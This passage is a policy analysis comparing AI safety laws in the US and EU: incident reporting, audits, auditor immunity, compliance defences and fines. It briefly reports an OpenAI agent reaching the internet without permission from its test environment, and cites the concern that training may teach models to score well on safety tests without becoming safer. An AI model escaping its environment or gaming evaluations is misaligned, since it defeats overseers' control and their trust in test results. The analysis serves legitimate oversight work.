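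The federal bill counts any "loss of control" as a reportable incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum, interprets this to include any model escaping its test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have owed the government a report when its staff first saw an agent reach the internet without permission, in late May or early June, more than a month before the attack. But the bill doesn't define the term, so OpenAI could have argued that a single agent reaching the internet didn't qualify.

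In return for these duties, the bill would stop states from adding requirements that developers disclose red-team results about catastrophic risks. The office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the package with Obernolte, expects it to move the California, New York and Illinois safety laws to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). States could still demand test results about ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice.

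Obernolte introduced the bill in July and hoped for a hearing in November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for safety rules, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

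### What an investigator would learn

The next table applies the five accountability questions to each measure, assuming that the harm is one the measure covers.

| Measure | Did anyone test for it? | What did the tests find? | Who knew before release? | What changed, and did anyone retest it? | By what standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the EU code | The regulator learns | The regulator learns | Partly | Changes, but not always a retest | The developer's own, which the regulator can challenge |
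| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In summary | In summary | No | Only if the summary includes it | The developer's own |
| SB 315 | In summary | In summary | No | Only if the summary or audit includes it | The developer's own, with a check that it complied |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | Planned changes; a new assessment if officials order one | The benefits must outweigh the catastrophic risk |
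| SB 813, AB 1405 and the Accord | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | None set |

None of these measures requires a developer to name the people who read a particular result. The EU code calls for companies to assign responsibility for risk, and the federal bill has auditors examine whether senior staff have real authority over it. An investigator might learn which job carried the responsibility, but not whether the person in that job saw the pharmacists' findings. Allison-Hope and Wallace use a test from financial reporting, in which information is material if leaving it out could change a reader's decision. The names of the people who read the findings meet that test for a court considering punitive damages.

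The larger problem is that most of these laws don't cover the painkiller case. California's law and the federal bill define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. In the earlier calculation, the chatbot put 20 people in hospital every year, but each would count as a separate incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk mentions public health, so it might cover a model that misled patients on a large scale, but it probably wouldn't cover one woman's injury.

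The definitions also leave out some kinds of terrorism. The federal bill's definition covers help with planning an attack only if the help concerns a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon and isn't publicly available. The bombing and grid attacks in GAO's tests fall outside that definition, so a developer could comply with the bill without testing for them.

Lawmakers set these limits to avoid burdening every chatbot with rules meant for disasters, and an ordinary injury can already lead to a lawsuit. But people with ordinary injuries are the least able to afford legal discovery. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, co-wrote a paper warning that industry proposals focus on catastrophe and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*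 (2026).

### Audit now, or publish the evidence first

Many reformers want mandatory audits soon. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that proposes levels of audit assurance, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. AVERI wants audits for every frontier developer. OpenAI supports the federal bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

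Cotra thinks this is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to test it, she writes, and neither exists for this risk. For example, companies report how their models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests. She describes companies' statements about their safety as "far too high-level and imprecise" to prove or disprove.

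Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that readers don't have to rely on the investigators' judgement. Outside scientists could then help write standards. She wants them involved because they would suffer from a disaster but gain less than company employees do from moving quickly. In the end, she wants enforceable standards, including international ones.

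Her argument matters for the federal bill because the bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. In a hypothetical case, two auditors value a model's benefits at $50 billion and agree that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and passes the model because the expected loss is $1 billion, while the second puts it at 1 in 10 and fails the model because the expected loss is $100 billion. The auditors have no accepted method for determining which probability is right.

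The bill deals with this by having each auditor propose its own methods when it applies for a licence. The government could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if a model the auditor had approved turned out to be unsafe. Methods could then improve, but a developer could also choose and pay the auditor whose methods suited it best. The bill's drafters evidently saw this danger, since it makes auditors disclose their funding and asks GAO to report each year on their independence.

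Cotra's argument is weaker against a more modest kind of audit, which checks whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and showed them to the right manager. An auditor doesn't need a science of AI risk to do this. In the painkiller case, an auditor with access to the files could have checked all three in a few days, and pharmacists already know which answers are dangerous. Such audits could begin while scientists argue about how to measure loss of control.

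Even a modest audit needs records to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, supports the federal bill but argues that oversight comes too late unless companies keep records at the time of the events. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports and redacted passages for years, but it doesn't directly require them to log each test as they run it. An auditor who arrived a year later might find only a summary written for the audit.

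Bogen told an interviewer that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Under the bill, the government could fine a developer for failing to answer its auditor, but there is no separate fine for carrying out a poor plan or no plan at all. Officials would write the rules on when a company must fix a problem. If the danger were imminent, the Commerce Secretary could order the company to stop using the model, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

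### When compliance becomes a defence

A developer that meets these requirements could defend itself after an injury by telling a jury that it had published its framework, passed its audit and broken no law. If the requirements are weak, complying with them would give the company a more persuasive claim than "extensively red-teamed" without showing that its testing was adequate.

SB 813 shows how lawmakers can create and limit such a defence. LegiPlex's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes an early version that might have protected developers from liability if a recognised body had certified their models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later draft would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law contains neither the protection nor the two levels of standard. Under it,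 an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

That wording still favours developers a little. Under the law, having been audited is relevant whatever the auditor concluded, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A developer could mention its audit to the jury, and the plaintiff's lawyer would have to obtain the report to find out whether the audit was any good. But the lawyer could at least ask for a report written by someone outside the company.

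The federal bill gives auditors broad immunity from lawsuits but gives developers none. If an AI system that a licensed auditor had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing proof. An auditor that followed the rules could not be liable at all. Without some protection, few firms might agree to audit a technology that could kill thousands of people. But this immunity also gives auditors less reason to be careful, because carelessness would put only their licence and reputation at risk.

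A company that follows an official EU technical standard will be able to claim that it has met its duties under the AI Act. The code of practice gives weaker protection, because the Commission can still find that a signatory fell short. Following either one doesn't settle whether a defective product injured somebody, which is a matter for product liability law. American courts usually treat safety laws as a minimum too, so a company can obey them all and still be negligent.

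Small penalties may protect companies more than any legal defence. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million. Illinois could fine the same company $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.005 per cent of its revenue. The federal bill's daily fine would take 600 days to add up to the EU maximum.

Enforcement so far gives little evidence of whether these laws work, mostly because they are so new. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The accusation is not a legal finding, and only California's attorney general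 can take such a case to court.

The dispute shows a weakness in any law that holds companies to their own promises, because a vague promise is hard to break. A company can also replace a demanding promise with an easier one, and California requires only that it publish its reasons within 30 days. Developers that write precise limits take on more legal risk than those that write vague ones. The federal bill would reduce the advantage of being vague by letting officials set minimum requirements for every framework. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk already gives its attorney general a way to challenge some vague promises.
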